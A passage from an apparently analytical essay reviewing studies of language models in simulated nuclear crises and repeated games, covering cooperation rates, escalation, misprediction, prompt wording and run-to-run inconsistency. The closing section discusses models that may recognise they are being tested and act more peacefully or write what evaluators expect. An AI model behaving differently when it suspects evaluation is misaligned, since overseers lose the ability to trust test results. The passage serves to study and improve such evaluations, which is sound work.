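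Nearly all the wars began in the first period, before agents could read each other's messages and be reassured by them. Yet the number of first-period wars fell from 51 to 33 when messages were going to be delivered. Agents had to write a message in every version, so knowing that the other side would see it probably made them more peaceful. There were too few later wars to show whether the messages themselves helped.

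This game is a better test of trust than of deterrence, because an attack ends it before anyone can retaliate. Its payoffs also make both agents greedy in Kydd's sense, since each gains more from exploiting a peaceful rival than from mutual peace.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found much less uniform behaviour. The study covers 25 models from seven developers and 38 kinds of game. The models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, which has the same order of payoffs but continues after one side defects, and they knew how many rounds there would be. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all.

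The models scored similarly on strategic reasoning and coordination, but their overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-round versions. The wide range among models makes it hard to predict an artificial agent's behavior from its ability to reason. Jervis said that a rational theory of states has to get their values from outside the theory, and these models seem to differ mainly in their values. Affonso cannot rule out that some models instead cooperate in the last round because they know backward induction but do not apply it.

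Cooperation also changed between generations. Among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3. Among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 percent in GPT-5 Mini, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. A model's behaviour in one game does not predict its behaviour in another. Payne nicknamed Gemini 3 Flash "the Madman", yet it cooperated more than half the time in Affonso's study.

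### Optimism and projection

Critics of deterrence theory can find support in the errors Payne's models made in predicting each other's behavior. GPT-5.2 repeatedly predicted more restraint than its rivals showed. Its average error was 43 points, about the distance between a major conventional assault and a first nuclear warning. Payne compares these errors to wishful thinking before the First World War.

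Some of the error has simpler causes. Accidents could only make a rival's action more extreme, so even a model that predicted its rival's intentions perfectly would have guessed slightly too low. GPT-5.2 also faced the two more aggressive models, while each of them had GPT-5.2 as an opponent. If all three had forecast moderate behaviour, GPT-5.2 would have looked the most optimistic.

Payne also finds projection, in which a model assumes that its rival thinks as it does. When Claude did more than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration" and did not consider that Claude might be misleading it on purpose. Projection resembles the ordinary misperceptions that Jervis described. But Payne supports the finding with a few passages from about 780,000 words of model reasoning, so it is hard to know how common projection was.

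Gemini made a different mistake in one deadline game. GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out, so Gemini concluded that it was bluffing again. GPT-5.2 then chose a series of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, but its public signal that turn matched the action it chose. Gemini could not yet see the signal because both sides moved at once. Israeli intelligence made a similar error in 1973, when it relied on a belief that had been accurate until Egypt's plans changed.

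Accidents, which occurred in 18 of the 21 games, were another source of misreading. No model ever told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, and rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne sees this as a bias toward blaming character over circumstance. But accidents affected at most 15 percent of nuclear-level actions, so a rival that assumed an escalation was deliberate would usually have been right. Claims of an accident would also have been easy to fake.

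None of this shows motivated bias, since a model can underestimate a rival for reasons unrelated to its stake in the crisis. But language models would make the critics' theory unusually easy to test. Historians can rarely find two people with identical information and different stakes, but a researcher could give one copy of a model the role of a losing leader, give another copy the same information but no role, and ask both to forecast the rival's next move. If the leader's forecasts were consistently more optimistic, its position would be affecting its beliefs.

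### How the question is put

The way researchers describe a crisis can also change what a model does. Payne's prompts described State Beta's leader as cunning, dramatic and unpredictable, and State Alpha's as cautious but worried about looking weak. Gemini referred to unpredictability as a strategy in 29 percent of its turns, but some of this may have been Gemini playing the character it was given. When it played Beta, Claude also described its unpredictable reputation as useful. Payne answers that the models kept their distinctive styles when they swapped roles. This is good evidence that the models differ, but every game used these two characters, so we don't know how aggressive the models would have been without them.

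In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested wording more systematically. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate, with options from no escalation to nuclear use. The researchers put different countries in the same situation.

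The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. The difference may reflect bias, or it may be realistic, because some states' doctrines rely more on early nuclear threats. When advising China, the models sometimes cited the country's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

The researchers also added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. These sentences raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models. Because frightening language had only a small effect on GPT-5.2 here, its much larger change in Payne's tournament probably came mostly from the rules and the approaching deadline. The comparison is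 rough, since this study used single questions and Payne's used long games.

Actual nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers. This does not contradict Payne's results, because advising a state on a single decision is very different from trying to win a game against an escalating rival. But it makes it harder to conclude from his study that language models are generally eager to use nuclear weapons.

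The available options also affect what models choose. Jensen and colleagues reran some questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. The models took it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. They often proposed combinations, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, or cooperation on certain conditions. Payne's players could make only one-sided concessions and couldn't offer an exchange like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis. This may help explain why they never conceded anything.

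### Answers that change from run to run

Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a new random order each time. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, with rates from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 percent of the escalation questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

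These figures make the models seem more erratic than they are. A model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time would give the same answer in all five runs only about 44 percent of the time. There is also no human comparison, and a panel of experts might not repeat its answers perfectly either. Even so, a government that consulted such a model once could get a nuclear recommendation that it would not get if it asked again.

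Neither side of the 1989 debate said much about errors like this. A rational player may randomise to keep a rival guessing, but these models were giving advice and had no rival to outguess. A rational adviser could also alternate between two equally good options, though it would be strange for nuclear and non-nuclear options to be equally good so often. The critics described systematic errors. Motivated bias, for example, should push a leader the same way each time the question is repeated.

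In the basic inequality, a threat stops a challenger completely once resistance is likely enough. If the challenger is randomly inconsistent, a better threat may only make an attack less likely each time the question comes up. If a model wrongly recommends an attack at random 15 percent of the time, asking it five times and following the majority cuts the error rate to about 3 percent, but this would not correct a bias that all five answers share. A consistent model is also not necessarily cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation questions and recommended nuclear use most often.

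### Models that know they are playing

The models in these studies had good reason to think no real lives were at risk. Chupilkin's prompt described the situation as a "repeated strategic game", and Payne's described a conflict between State Alpha and State Beta. Jensen and colleagues used real countries but asked multiple-choice questions. None of the three papers reports checking whether the models suspected a test, or whether that suspicion affected their choices.

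Suspecting that a crisis is simulated could make a model either more or less willing to use nuclear weapons. It may use them as freely as a person playing a board game if it thinks it is playing a strategy game, but show more restraint than it would in a real crisis if it thinks its developers are testing its safety. GPT-5.2's insistence on avoiding population centres could reflect a lasting preference or what the model had learned to write for evaluators. Researchers cannot correct for the effect of suspicion without knowing its direction.

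The experimenters asked the models to write out their reasoning. Payne and Chupilkin call this reasoning private, though it was hidden only from the other player. Chupilkin warns that these explanations are text written under experimental instructions and may not reveal how a model reached its choice.

A better test would run the same crisis in several versions, some with obvious signs of an experiment and others with realistic cables, maps and intelligence reports. If the model's choices changed as the signs disappeared, its suspicion of being tested would partly explain them. If the choices stayed the same, researchers could be somewhat more confident in the results, although a model that suspected a test every time would also show no change.

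The newest models in these studies were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so none of the studies covers the models released in the autumn of 2026. Affonso's findings are a strong reason not to assume that those models behave like their predecessors. If they are also better at recognising tests, more peaceful play could mean that they are easier to deter, or only that they play more peacefully when they recognise a test.
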